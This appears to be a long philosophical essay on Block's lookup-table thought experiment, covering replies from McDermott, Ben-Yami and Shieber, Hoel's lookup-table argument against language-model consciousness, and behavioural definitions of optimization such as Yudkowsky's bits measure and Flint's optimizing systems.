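Block supports his intuition by saying that all the intelligence the machine exhibits is that of its programmers. He rejects the obvious objection that this would be true of any machine. If we ever build an intelligent machine, he says, we will presumably do it by giving it ways of learning and solving problems, and its intelligence will then be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents. But if the string-searcher makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation, and his colleagues might say, "Jones thought of that pun—he is so clever."

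Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent". We normally judge intelligence by what people say and do, and he has added a condition about what goes on inside. In reply, he describes a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. The man plays black against the first and white against the second, copying the first grandmaster's moves against the second and the second's replies against the first. Anyone who thought him a genius would change their mind on learning that he was using this method, which he found in a comic book. So the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances, and Block has not changed it.

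The chess player shows this much, but he is a poor model for the table because he never had the capacity to play brilliant chess on his own. If either grandmaster goes home, he has no more good moves to play. He is like a two-way radio, which produces sensible remarks as long as somebody intelligent is speaking at the other end. Block compares the machine to a radio too, and calls both conduits for intelligence. But the person at the other end of the radio has to hear the questions, while the programmers never hear the judge and could all be dead by the time the conversation begins. Block concludes that the machine has a capacity to respond sensibly and the radio doesn't. He needs this difference because a machine without that capacity would not be a counterexample to the neo-Turing Test conception.

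McDermott denies that there is such a difference if people wrote the table. He starts with an actor who types Aunt Bertha's replies live, which is plainly cheating. He then imagines a crowd of actors who stay one step ahead of the judge. Each actor records a reply to one remark the judge might make next, and the judge hears the recording that fits. A much larger crowd stays two steps ahead, and so on, until the actors have recorded the entire tree before the test starts. The delay grows at each stage, but the judge is still hearing from the actors, and McDermott sees no credible point where this stops being true. He therefore disqualifies any table that people wrote by acting out the conversations.

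But his series does contain a sharp boundary, just before the last stage. At every earlier stage, the actors keep working after the conversation has started, and which replies they record next depends on what the judge has typed. At the last stage, nothing the judge types affects the actors. Block uses this feature to separate his machine from a radio. McDermott may be right that the replies express the actors' thoughts and not the machine's, and Block agrees, but it doesn't follow that the machine lacks the capacity to give those replies.

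### The missing richness

Block considers the charge that his argument is chauvinistic, since a creature very unlike us could protest that we are unintelligent by its standards. He replies that his machine is unintelligent because it lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, not because it differs from us. He guesses that this richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he can't say much more. He compares himself to someone who hears a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive, and who can reject it without having a better one.

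This is a fair way to argue as long as everyone agrees about the paper clip. It doesn't help with disputed cases, because Block has no test for richness. Someone asking whether the table is an optimizer is slightly better off, because internal search is a specific candidate for what the table is missing.

Block also considers what he would say if human beings, himself included, turned out to work like his machine. He compares this to asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God. The atheist would have to admit that God would then exist, but he needn't stop being an atheist. On one theory of meaning, "intelligence" refers to whatever kind of processing goes on in human beings. Block accepts that if this theory is right and we are string-searchers, then string-searchers are intelligent. His claim that the machine isn't intelligent would then depend on the empirical claim that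 we don't work that way, which he thinks both common sense and cognitive psychology support. It is hard to believe that someone long ago wrote down his article and your reply to it, and put them both in your brain.

In a footnote, Block goes further. He suspects that the word "intelligent" has some minimum descriptive content, so that no discovery could show string-searchers to be intelligent, just as no discovery could show that tigers are ideas. On this view, if we turned out to be string-searchers, we would have to conclude that we weren't intelligent. That is harder to accept than the reply in his main text, and his argument against behaviourism doesn't depend on it.

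### Is the fault in the machine's behaviour?

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) agrees that Block's machine isn't intelligent but disputes the reason. He argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, and that the example in fact supports some version of behaviourism. He compares the machine to a man who recites love poetry to a woman while somebody else whispers the lines to him. The man says the right words but isn't really wooing her, and the machine likewise only gives the answers its programmers told it to give.

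This can't be right if "behaviour" means only which words come out in response to which words go in, because the table and Aunt Bertha then behave identically by stipulation. One possible difference is that a table written last year can't discuss this morning's news, but Block points out that an intelligent person may know nothing about current events either, and that the programmers could choose to imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has been out of touch for 25 years. Another is that the table will give the same replies if a second judge types the same things as the first. McDermott answers that any physical system would do this if we could reset it to its original state after each conversation.

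So Ben-Yami's reply needs a wider notion of behaviour, on which reciting and answering are different acts even when the words are the same. This is a natural way to talk, and we can often tell the two apart without examining anyone's brain, by looking for someone whispering the words. The reply then challenges the sixth premise, because the table and Aunt Bertha might differ in where their words came from rather than in how they process information.

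We can test Ben-Yami's explanation by imagining a table with the same entries that came into being by accident. Nobody would have told it what to say, but Block would still call it unintelligent because its processing is just as simple. Anyone who agrees needs an explanation other than prompting. Perhaps the table is unintelligent because its replies were all fixed before the questions came, whoever or whatever fixed them. But this is a fact about how the machine works, and a behaviourist who appeals to it has conceded much of what psychologism claims. Ben-Yami's explanation seems to fit the table that Block described better than it fits tables in general.

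### The case for an intelligent table

McDermott offers a different way to produce the table, one that involves no authors at all. He assumes that there could be a computer program that models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to have her beliefs and intentions, though perhaps not her conscious experience. The program runs in a loop. On each turn t it reads the judge's remark rₜ, combines it with its present stock of beliefs Kₜ₋₁, and works out a reply sₜ and an updated stock of beliefs:

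(sₜ, Kₜ) = react(rₜ, Kₜ₋₁).

Here "react" stands for all the program's reasoning. A second program, a compiler, now rewrites the first. It begins by replacing the instruction to read a remark and react to it with an enormous list of cases, one for each remark that the judge could make. Within each case, r₁ and K₀ are both known, so react(r₁, K₀) has a fixed value, and the compiler replaces the whole calculation with an instruction to print s₁. If the program would have used a random number, the compiler picks one in advance. It then takes K₁ as the starting point for the second turn and does the same again, until the hour has run out on every branch. What remains is a list of the form

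T(r₁) = s₁, T(r₁, r₂) = s₂, T(r₁, r₂, r₃) = s₃, …

This is the tree-searcher's table, which no longer contains the stocks of beliefs because nothing uses them. If the original program's stock of beliefs included that Aunt Bertha's husband was called Herb, the table stores "Herb" at every point where the judge might ask for his name.

Compilers routinely make such changes to speed programs up. A compiler may replace a loop that performs a step three times with three copies of the step. The program's abilities stay the same throughout the series, and McDermott finds no plausible point at which it stops being intelligent. He concludes that if the model has mental states, so does the table, and that no one can dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand.

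McDermott also explains why people dismiss it. They picture a clerk who looks things up without needing to understand anything, like a person who can give square roots only by consulting a printed table. McDermott calls this misplaced anthropomorphism. Every computer looks up stored instructions to determine its next step, and nobody thinks this settles whether the program it is running is intelligent. The drawing of a tree is also misleading. Any program that runs for a limited time and never returns to an earlier state can be drawn as a tree of states, but the drawing doesn't show how the machine gets from one state to the next, which might take a lot of reasoning.

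That last point is a good one, but it doesn't help the case for a machine that only looks up its replies. And a compiler guarantees only that the new program will give the same outputs as the old. Block denies that this is enough to preserve intelligence, so the guarantee can't count against him. The important change in the series happens when the compiler replaces react(r₁, K₀) with its value, which moves the reasoning from runtime to build time, like the comparison of moves in the tic-tac-toe table. This happens one case at a time, so there may be no single step at which the intelligence vanishes, but it can still be lost gradually.

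McDermott describes the compiler's work as perfectly mindless, but the compiler has to carry out the model's reasoning, or something equivalent, to find out what the model would say in each case. If running the model amounts to thinking, then compiling the table involves a great deal of thinking, because the compiler runs through every conversation that Aunt Bertha could have. The table could then be a record of that thinking and do none of its own.

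McDermott's table does weaken one of Block's explanations. No member of any team thought of the pun, so Block can't attribute its cleverness to Jones. He has to rely entirely on the simplicity of the table's processing, and therefore on the richness that he couldn't define.

The table could also count as having a mind, or at least beliefs, if inner workings don't matter. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, points out that on a purely behavioural view even an object made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous, if it always acted and reacted like someone who believed this. A table controlling a suitable robot would qualify on the same grounds. His main argument for disregarding the underlying machinery is the practical one that we care what our friends believe because we care what they would do, feel and infer.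 But on his own view belief also involves conscious experiences, such as feeling revolted at the sight of the dungarees, so a table that behaved perfectly and felt nothing would be at most a borderline believer.

### Simulating a person particle by particle

At the end of his paper, Block describes some machines other than tables that he thinks are also arguably unintelligent. They are part of his reply to Daniel Dennett, who wanted to rule out the string-searcher by requiring that intelligence avoid its explosive growth in size. The first machine starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body. It uses Newton's laws to calculate how they will move as light from the screen reaches your eyes, including what your fingers will type. A robot controlled by this machine would behave exactly as you would. Block thinks that when you do philosophy, the machine isn't doing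 philosophy but computing the paths of particles in order to mimic you.

Block then moves to machines that would be easier to build, one that simulates your neurons and one that simulates your psychology. To make his verdict on the second more persuasive, he replaces the robot's computer with a tiny man who reads only Chinese and has a manual describing how your mind works. If somebody asks who your favourite philosopher is, you think for a moment and say "Heraclitus". When the robot is asked, the man receives a description of how the question sounds, uses the manual to work out what noise you would make, and has the robot make it. He understands neither the question nor the answer. Block says it is "hardly obvious" that manipulating descriptions of your thinking is itself thinking, and acknowledges that he has only sketched an argument.

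None of his explanations for the table's stupidity applies to these machines. Nobody wrote their replies in advance, so no programmer deserves the credit for a pun. They do an immense amount of work on each remark after it arrives, so their processing isn't simple. If your reply depends on several intermediate steps in your brain, the simulation goes through states that correspond to those steps, whereas the table goes straight to the reply.

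Block therefore needs another reason, and he gives one in a footnote. He thinks some machines that manipulate symbols are intelligent, even if little men inside them do the manipulating. He says the psychology simulator is not intelligent, because the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among our mental states. This claim is plausible for a simulator in which a man consults a manual and deduces what noise to make. It is much less clear for a detailed simulation of a brain, in which the state representing one neuron's firing causes the state representing the next neuron's firing.

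In the same footnote, Block cites an example from the philosopher William Lycan that casts doubt on intuitions of this kind. Lycan asked readers to imagine themselves shrunk to the size of a molecule and standing inside somebody's sensory cortex. They would see molecules bouncing about, and it might strike them as absurd that this had anything to do with a person's experience. Block accepts that the example shows how easily such intuitions can be manipulated. He hopes to have avoided the problem with the string-searcher by attributing our reaction to the extreme simplicity of its processing, but he can't do the same for the simulators.

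These simulators also matter to McDermott's argument, which begins with a program that models Aunt Bertha and assumes that such a program could have her beliefs. If Block is right about simulators, that program can't merely deduce her replies from a description of her mind. Even if he is wrong, it doesn't follow that the table is intelligent. The simulator works out its reply while the judge waits, so anyone who thinks intelligence depends on processing has a reason to treat the two differently.

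## Whether it matters that the table could not be built

The conversational table that Block and McDermott disagree about could not exist in our universe. This may not weaken an argument about the meaning of "intelligent", but it does affect what we can infer from a conversation with a real machine.

### How fast tables grow

Suppose an agent can receive any of P inputs at each step and runs for T steps. There are P possible histories after one step, P² after two, and so on, so a table with a row for every history has

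P + P² + … + Pᵀ = P(Pᵀ − 1)/(P − 1)

rows. For the vacuum cleaner, P = 4 and T = 10, which gives 1,398,100. About three-quarters of those rows are for histories of the full length. When P is large, nearly all of them are, and Pᵀ is a good estimate of the total. Doubling the length of a conversation therefore roughly squares the size of its table.

Block estimated the size of his machine. He started from the psychologist George Miller's figure of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, supposed ("utterly arbitrarily") that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's talk. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. This count covers both sides of the conversation, as the string-searcher requires. The tree-searcher needs only the judge's side, so if the judge types half of the sentences, the table has about 10⁷⁵⁰ rows. But the judge doesn't have to make sense. If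 he can type any of the 10³⁰ grammatical sentences, the tree-searcher also needs (10³⁰)⁵⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ rows.

Yudkowsky's figure in *GAZP vs. GLUT* is for a shorter conversation in Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words. Twenty remarks of ten words each make 200 words, and 850²⁰⁰ is about 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵. This count includes both sides of the conversation and remarks that are just jumbled words. If the judge makes ten of the remarks, P is 850¹⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁹, T is 10, and the table has about 9 × 10²⁹² rows.

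*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) mentions a cosmological estimate that no observable process can involve more than roughly 10¹²² bits of information. Even the smaller Basic English table has over 10¹⁷⁰ times that many rows. A ten-word reply takes about a hundred bits to store, so a table within the limit could answer at most four remarks by the judge.

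### Logical and physical possibility

None of this affects Block's argument against the behaviourist definition of intelligence, which requires only that the machine be logically possible. But he also considers a behaviourist who gives up the definition and says that the link between intelligence and sensible replies is more like a background law of psychology, which an imaginary machine might not refute.

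Block first answers that nobody has given a reason to expect such a law to help psychologists. He then suggests that the machine might be physically possible. If matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible, there is no limit to how much information fits in a given space, and the tapes could fit inside a human head. He imagines electron-sized creatures doing the recording for us. This part of his reply now looks weak, because it conflicts with estimates like the one Aaronson cites.

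Finally, Block argues that physics is irrelevant. The amount of information that fits in a given space depends on the laws of physics, so the machine could exist in a world with different physics but the same human psychology. The supposed law would be false there, so it can't be a law of our psychology. This inference seems too quick. Biologists can soundly generalize that very heavy land animals have thick legs, even if this would be false in a world with weaker gravity. A generalization about minds could depend on physics in the same way. Block's argument is therefore much stronger against a definition of intelligence than against a claim about what accompanies intelligence in our universe.

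Block also suggests ways to make the machine smaller. It could use Basic English, and it needn't be perfect, because people taking a long Turing test would misread sentences, get bored and complain about the test. A machine that did only as well as most people might combine a modest number of stored trees with tricks like ELIZA's. He admits that such tricks would only delay the explosion in size, and that for a long enough test the machine might be on the verge of collapsing into a black hole.

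McDermott reasonably insists that the table must be exhaustive and not rely on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". Block attributes our low opinion of the table to the extreme simplicity of its processing, and a trick that saves a lot of memory usually adds processing. Someone who replaces most of the rows with clever rules therefore can't assume that the result is still unintelligent.

### Tests of unlimited length

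One might object that Block's test is unfair because it has a time limit, and any given table would eventually run out of entries if the judge could continue indefinitely. Block replies that people couldn't continue indefinitely either. Few could pass a test that lasted ninety years, and nobody could pass one that lasted five hundred. Even if medicine ended death from natural causes, people would still die in accidents, and the programmers could write enough conversation to last for the median lifespan.

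A better version of the objection comes from linguistics. Noam Chomsky holds that we have the capacity to understand sentences of any length, and that we fail with very long ones only because of limited memory, boredom, death and other interference. In that sense, we can presumably also converse for ever, which a table can't do. Block accepts this, but he says that describing the capacity requires distinguishing a person's language mechanisms from their memory and motives, which a behaviourist isn't allowed to do.

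This is a significant concession, even though it helps Block against behaviourism, because a table really does differ from a general method. A child who can do long multiplication can handle longer numbers if we give her more paper, but adding blank rows to a multiplication table doesn't let it handle them.

The behaviourist might imagine people who never die naturally but are otherwise unchanged. Block answers that people may have no way to erase old memories, so they would eventually be unable to converse normally. If we can remember at most two hundred years of conversation, a machine could also loop, returning to the beginning of the conversation after a thousand years. A being with a much better memory would find the machine unbearably repetitive, but it would find us repetitive too. Finally, Block suggests a machine whose programmers keep adding to the strings during the test without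 hearing the questions. It could converse indefinitely, and he would still call it unintelligent.

### Dennett's amendment

Dennett proposed adding a restriction to the definition, so that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that averts an exponential explosion of search. An explosion is exponential if each extra step multiplies the resources required, say by ten, so that three extra steps multiply them by a thousand. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working in artificial intelligence, had already described averting this explosion as the task of intelligence.

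The word "search" is slightly misleading here. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) points out that a lookup takes constant time however large the table is, while the table's size grows exponentially with the length of the sentences. The amendment therefore has to limit memory as well as time to exclude Block's machine.

Block says that accepting the amendment means accepting psychologism, because the amendment makes intelligence depend on how a system produces its replies. He then asks whether an intelligent system must avoid the explosion or only postpone it.

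If an intelligent system must avoid the combinatorial explosion altogether, many successful AI programs do not qualify. A chess program that examines every line of play does exponentially more work as it looks further ahead, so it stops after a few moves. Human thinking may work this way too, and we would hardly conclude that humans are unintelligent. If a system only has to postpone the explosion, a table may count as intelligent for any test short enough for the table to fit in the available space. Block thinks that, with some ingenuity, this might include a reasonable Turing test.

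Block also calls the amendment ad hoc and expects that other unintelligent machines would get around it. His example is the particle simulator, which needs no more equipment to run for a decade than for an hour, because it solves the same equations over and over.

The dilemma succeeds against Dennett's amendment as a definition, but its second half depends partly on how long a table can postpone the explosion, which we can calculate.

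### What a long conversation is evidence of

The computer scientist Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, did the calculation. He assumes that people speak at 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, which makes 16.7 bits per second. After t seconds, there are about 2^(16.7t) possible conversations. The machine has to store at least one bit for each, so the longest test it can pass is

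t = log₂(storage in bits) / 16.7.

Shieber makes a generous assumption about storage: one bit per Planck volume in a ball 6.9 billion light years in radius. About 10¹⁰⁴ Planck volumes fit in a cubic metre. The machine would still run out of storage after about 37 seconds. In a universe ten times as old, with a correspondingly larger ball, it would last 0.6 seconds longer.

Even this is too generous, because the contents of most of the storage would take billions of years to arrive. In a 37-second test, the machine can't use anything more than 37 light-seconds away. A store of that radius would last only 27 seconds, and shrinking it to 27 light-seconds makes hardly any difference. Research on quantum gravity suggests that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume, which lowers the limit to about 18 seconds. With a more realistic density of a trillion bits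 per cubic centimetre, a store one mile in radius would last less than six seconds.

Shieber's result concerns evidence, not the concept of intelligence. It is consistent with Block's claim that in some possible world an unintelligent table could pass an hour-long test. But a judge in our world who has had a few minutes of sensible conversation, on subjects he chose, knows that he isn't talking to a table. The machine must have a more compact way of producing its replies. This doesn't show that the machine is intelligent, since Block's simulators aren't tables either.

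The same point applies on a smaller scale to arithmetic. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives the example of a child who has memorized the products of all two-digit and three-digit numbers. A table of products for pairs of ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰ rows. If a child multiplies such numbers correctly whenever we ask, we can be confident that she knows a method, although it is logically possible that she has memorized the answers.

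The 2015 paper on cognition applies this reasoning to people. Human beings can pass a Turing test, but a table big enough to pass one would not fit in the observable universe, so the mind can't be a table. This supports Block's view that we are not string-searchers, but again has no bearing on the concept of intelligence.

Critics of the philosopher John Searle also brought up the size of the table. Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. According to Aaronson, many critics objected that Searle encourages us to picture something as simple as a giant table. A program compact enough to exist would need representations of abstract concepts, abilities to learn and reason, and much else we expect to find in a mind.

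In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Hector Levesque argues against Searle by replacing the Chinese room with a simpler one, whose required behaviour is easier to analyse. He claims that even this behaviour is too complex to produce without the appropriate mental qualities. If he meant that no logically possible mechanism could produce it, a table of the right answers would be a counterexample. The claim is more plausible if it covers only mechanisms that could actually exist. Behaviour would then be good evidence of mental qualities, which Block doesn't need to deny.

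Aaronson uses the table for a different purpose, to respond to the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that computers can't do everything that human mathematicians do. Aaronson observes that people judge each other to be conscious after a short exchange, for which he allows a generous 10²⁰ bits. There are finitely many exchanges of that length, so a finite table could list what a person would say next in each of them. Anyone who claims that no computer program could pass the Turing test must therefore address the resources the program would need.

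They could conjecture that every program that passes needs time, memory or code that grows exponentially with the length of the test, so that the table is essentially the best anyone can do. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this and little hope of a proof. Mathematicians haven't yet proved even that P ≠ NP, which says roughly that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check.

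Aaronson also considers whether the difference between exponential and more modest growth could separate a mindless table from a sentient program with the same behaviour. He finds the idea extremely interesting but is "reluctant to take a position". He therefore disputes neither Block's verdict on the table nor the value of conversation as evidence. His own argument is about whether somebody could write a program that passes.

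McDermott does dispute Block's verdict, though not because of the table's size. He thinks his own compiled table might be intelligent even though it would be as enormous as Block's. He discusses a defence of Turing by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who say that an impossibly large table would matter only if Turing had meant to define thinking. They say he claimed only that, in the actual world, machines that do well in his game think. McDermott agrees that Turing wasn't offering a definition, but says he doesn't see what difference the possible worlds make. Shieber's calculation suggests that they do make a difference, because if Turing's claim is only about the actual world, a machine that can't exist there is not a counterexample to it.

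### Hoel's argument about consciousness

A recent dispute about language models raises the same issue about consciousness, whereas Block was writing about thought or reason. A conscious being has experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. A system might conceivably reason without experiencing anything, or feel pain while hardly reasoning at all, so deciding whether it has one capacity doesn't settle whether it has the other.

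The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, starts from what it takes to test a theory of consciousness. A test compares two functions from observations, O, to possible experiences, E:

pred: O → E and inf: O → E.

The theory supplies pred, which predicts a system's experience from data about its internal workings, such as a brain scan. The other function, inf, infers the experience from what the system says or does, such as pressing a button when it sees a flash. If the two consistently disagree, the theory is false.

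If the system is replaced with another that has different workings but the same outputs, the inferences stay the same. If the theory's predictions change, they no longer match the inferences, and Hoel counts the theory as falsified without anyone running an experiment. If the predictions can't change, because they depend only on the outputs, no test could contradict the theory, and Hoel calls it trivial. His example is the view that anything that acts conscious is conscious.

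Hoel then applies this to a lookup table. A table has no dynamics and no flow of information between parts, so a theory on which it is conscious can depend only on its function from inputs to outputs. The same function determines the inferences, so the theory is trivial. He assumes that some non-trivial theory of consciousness is true, and concludes that tables are not conscious.

The rest of the argument connects the table to a language model, a neural network trained to continue text. Let M be a model whose weights stay fixed while people use it. By a standard theorem, a network N with a single, very wide layer between its input and output can approximate M's outputs as closely as we like. A table L can list the outputs of N. This gives a chain of substitutes,

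L ↔ N ↔ M,

with the same outputs throughout. A non-trivial theory that calls M conscious has to rely on something that M has and L lacks, perhaps its many layers. But whatever that is, it changes somewhere along the chain while the inferences stay the same, so Hoel counts the theory as falsified. A theory that relies on nothing of the kind is trivial. He concludes that no acceptable theory can call M conscious, and hence that M isn't.

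Hoel says that the only substantial difference between L and N is how far they compress the function, and that the shortest program for the function could replace the table in his argument.

He has several reasons for thinking that the argument doesn't apply to humans. It is unclear whether a person has a well-defined function to copy, and something about the brain might rule out a substitute, whereas known methods are enough to build the whole chain for a language model. He also argues that theories based on continual learning avoid both problems, and today's deployed language models don't learn continually. The explanation can't simply be that tables don't learn, because a table with a row for every history could reproduce the behaviour of a learner with a finite life. Its rows for later inputs would reflect whatever the learner had learned by then.

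### D'Costa's reply

In his 2026 blog post *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, Julian D'Costa objects that nobody could build the table at the bottom of the chain. His example is Pythia-12b, a fairly small language model that reads up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,688, which allows about 4 × 10⁹⁶³⁵ full-length inputs. The model takes up around 40 gigabytes, while D'Costa calculates that a table of its outputs would need 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes.

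He argues that inferences are supposed to be empirical, so we would have to build the table and observe its behavior before we could make any about it. Since we can't build it, inf(table) is undefined, and no inference can conflict with the theory's predictions. He adds that Hoel exempts humans partly because a substitute for a person might be impossible, and that language models should get the same exemption.

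A commenter writing as the paper's author replies below the post that substitutes don't have to be physically constructible. The commenter argues that if we could define a machine that would falsify general relativity, the theory wouldn't be saved by the machine being too big to build. The commenter also says that D'Costa ignores the rest of the chain, which includes networks easier to construct than the table.

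D'Costa is right that "constructible" is a misleading word for a table of that size. Hoel suggests that engineers might already be able to do some version of the conversion for a small enough language model, but few people would suspect that a model small enough to write out as a table is conscious. But the claim that inf(table) is undefined seems too strong. We know exactly what the table would output, because we defined it to match the model.

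We don't know whether those outputs would be evidence that the table was conscious. Hoel's argument requires them to be equally strong evidence for the table and the model, because otherwise a theory could call the model conscious and the table not conscious without contradicting any inference. But Block's table is a standard example of behaviour that stops being persuasive once we know how the machine works. Near the end of his post, D'Costa says that behaviour like a modern language model's must come from something with non-trivial internal structure, because the table wouldn't fit in the galaxy. If that is part of why we take behaviour as evidence of consciousness, that reason doesn't apply to an imaginary machine we already know is a table. This doesn't show that language models are conscious, or support the claim in D'Costa's title, since a system can have plenty of internal structure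 without experiencing anything.

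## Definitions of optimization that look only at behaviour

Several definitions of optimization rely only on what a system does, which people can agree on even if they disagree about whether a lookup table could think or feel. These definitions should give the same result for a planner and a table with the same policy. They do when we change only the environment, but the results can differ when we change the internals of the two systems.

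### Optimization power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposes a measure of how small a target a process has hit. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to measure how much of the whole space any group of them takes up. If there are finitely many, counting will do. The optimization power of a process that reaches outcome x is

−log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as x).

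Suppose a delivery company has 1,024 possible schedules for tomorrow, no two equally good, and a random pick is equally likely to choose any of them. A planner that compares them all and picks the best scores −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits, because only one schedule in 1,024 is that good. A lookup table that returns the same schedule for tomorrow's orders also scores 10 bits. The second-best schedule would score 9 bits, the hundredth-best about 3.4, and the worst 0.

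The planner made 1,023 comparisons and the table made none, but this doesn't affect the score. One commenter complained that the measure ignores the number of trials a process needs. Another distinguished power, which we can observe however a mind searches, from effort, which depends on the search method. A third cited a program that plays provably correct checkers, and took Yudkowsky's reasoning to imply that playing checkers requires no optimization power. Someone replied that it would be odd to call something an optimization problem only until we have the solutions. The formula supports this reply, since it gives the same number of bits however the solution was obtained.

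A single high score can also be luck. A program that picks schedules blindly averages about 1.4 bits, but it scores at least 10 bits about once in every 1,024 tries. A high score can even be evidence against an optimizer. One commenter pointed out that if any optimizer that might be present would score at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that there isn't one.

The score depends on what would have happened otherwise, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such measures, starts from a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. If the company's manager would have found the best schedule half the time anyway, the planner and the table each score only 1 bit.

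### Recovering from disturbances

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances. This definition emphasizes robustness to interference more than the improbability of the result. A ball in a valley still rolls to the bottom if nudged on the way, so it counts as an optimizing system, though a weak one. A bottle cap, which Daniel Filan had raised as a problem for some definitions, does not count. It keeps the water in an unlikely arrangement, but a molecule that gets outside has no tendency to return.

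Flint's definition applies to a whole physical system, including the optimizer and whatever it acts on. For the taxi that always drives to the station, the system is the taxi, its controller and the town. The basin contains all twenty junctions, and the target is the station.

If somebody tows each taxi from junction 7 to junction 15, both still reach the station, because the planner works out a new route and the table has a row for junction 15. The taxi with the table is therefore part of an optimizing system. A table with rows for "first turn", "second turn" and so on would work from only one starting point, so it would fail after the tow. A table can therefore pass Flint's test, provided its rows depend on where the taxi is.

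No disturbance to the outside world can make two controllers with exactly the same policy behave differently. Suppose the controllers are in identical towns and we disturb both towns in the same way. The controllers receive the same input, so they take the same action. If we leave aside chance and differences in speed, the towns are then in the same state again, and the argument repeats at the next step. A closed road might strand the taxi with the twenty-row table while the planner finds a way round, but only if the planner receives information about closures that the table doesn't. In that case, the two don't share a policy over all inputs.

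Suppose someone changes the table's row for junction 7 from "turn left" to "turn right", which leads to junction 6. If the shortest route from junction 6 to the station goes back through junction 7, the taxi will drive between the two forever. Every trip that passes through junction 7 fails, and nothing in the system repairs the row. With a giant table that has a row for every history, the taxi can recover after one wrong turn, because its history is now different and it uses rows that nobody has changed. Those rows contain what the planner would do at junction 6, however it got there.

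Changing the planner has more varied effects. If someone alters a running total while the planner is adding up a route, the taxi may take a wrong turn, but the planner recalculates at the next junction and recovers. Flint gives a similar example of a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate x to reduce (x² − 2)². If we change the estimate to 3 while the program is running, it still prints 1.414 at the end. If we changed the answer stored in a program that only looks it up, that program would print the wrong number from then on.

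Other changes to the planner do lasting damage. Reversing its comparison between routes, so that it picks the longest, could send the taxi the wrong way at most junctions, whereas a small change to the twenty-row table affects only one junction. If someone overwrites the planner's stored destination with the hospital's junction, the taxi drives to the hospital from anywhere in town. Flint calls this property retargetability. The twenty-row table lacks it, but the 400-row table has it if it reads the destination from an overwritable memory cell, so retargetability doesn't distinguish planners from tables in general.

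These internal disturbances can distinguish the two systems, but they are experiments on the mechanism, so an account that relies on them is not purely behavioural. Flint proposes asking only whether the whole system is an optimizing system, not whether the controller is an optimizer. He compares questions like the second to asking whether a car's fuel pump is the true "engine of locomotion".

That makes the definition hard to apply to what happens inside a computer. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, observe that an image classifier starts from a huge variety of pictures and narrows them down, layer by layer, to a single label. Its computation converges on a small target, but this doesn't seem to be the kind of internal optimization people worry about.

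### The intentional stance

Another behavioural approach starts from the three strategies that Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes for predicting what an object will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

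Dennett claims that a system really has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it. He requires that the attribution let us predict something we couldn't already predict. We could say that the lectern in a lecture room stays put because it wants to be at the centre of the civilized world and believes that it is there, but we already knew that it would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Assuming that a chess computer wants to win does help us predict its moves, because a player who wanted to win would consider only a few of the many legal ones.

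A table of good chess moves is just as predictable. We can expect it not to take a knight if doing so would lose a rook, even if we don't know that it is a table. Someone with a copy of the table could predict each move by looking it up, but Dennett denies that this would make any difference. Robert Nozick gives the example of Martians who can predict everything we do by calculating the motion of particles, and Dennett replies that they would still be missing a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares in countless ways, with different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the effect on the market will be much the same.

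Dennett also claims that this apparently shallow criterion severely constrains what goes on inside a believer. A simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank equally well if we connected it to different parts, so its internal states are hardly about temperature. If we add eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel, its inner structure has to become much more complex, and it becomes hard to use for anything but heating. But a lookup table could reproduce all the enriched thermostat's behaviour with more rows and the same simple method of choosing an action. Dennett's constraint is plausible for systems that can exist, since the table would soon be too large, but it doesn't follow from predictability alone.

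### Agents, devices and short descriptions

Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn a version of this idea into a calculation. They compare two ways of describing a system. A device description gives its outputs for each input, and an agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for that goal. If the two kinds of description are equally likely beforehand, then

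P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the average probability that the agent descriptions assign to the observed outputs, with some descriptions getting more weight than others, and D is the same for devices.

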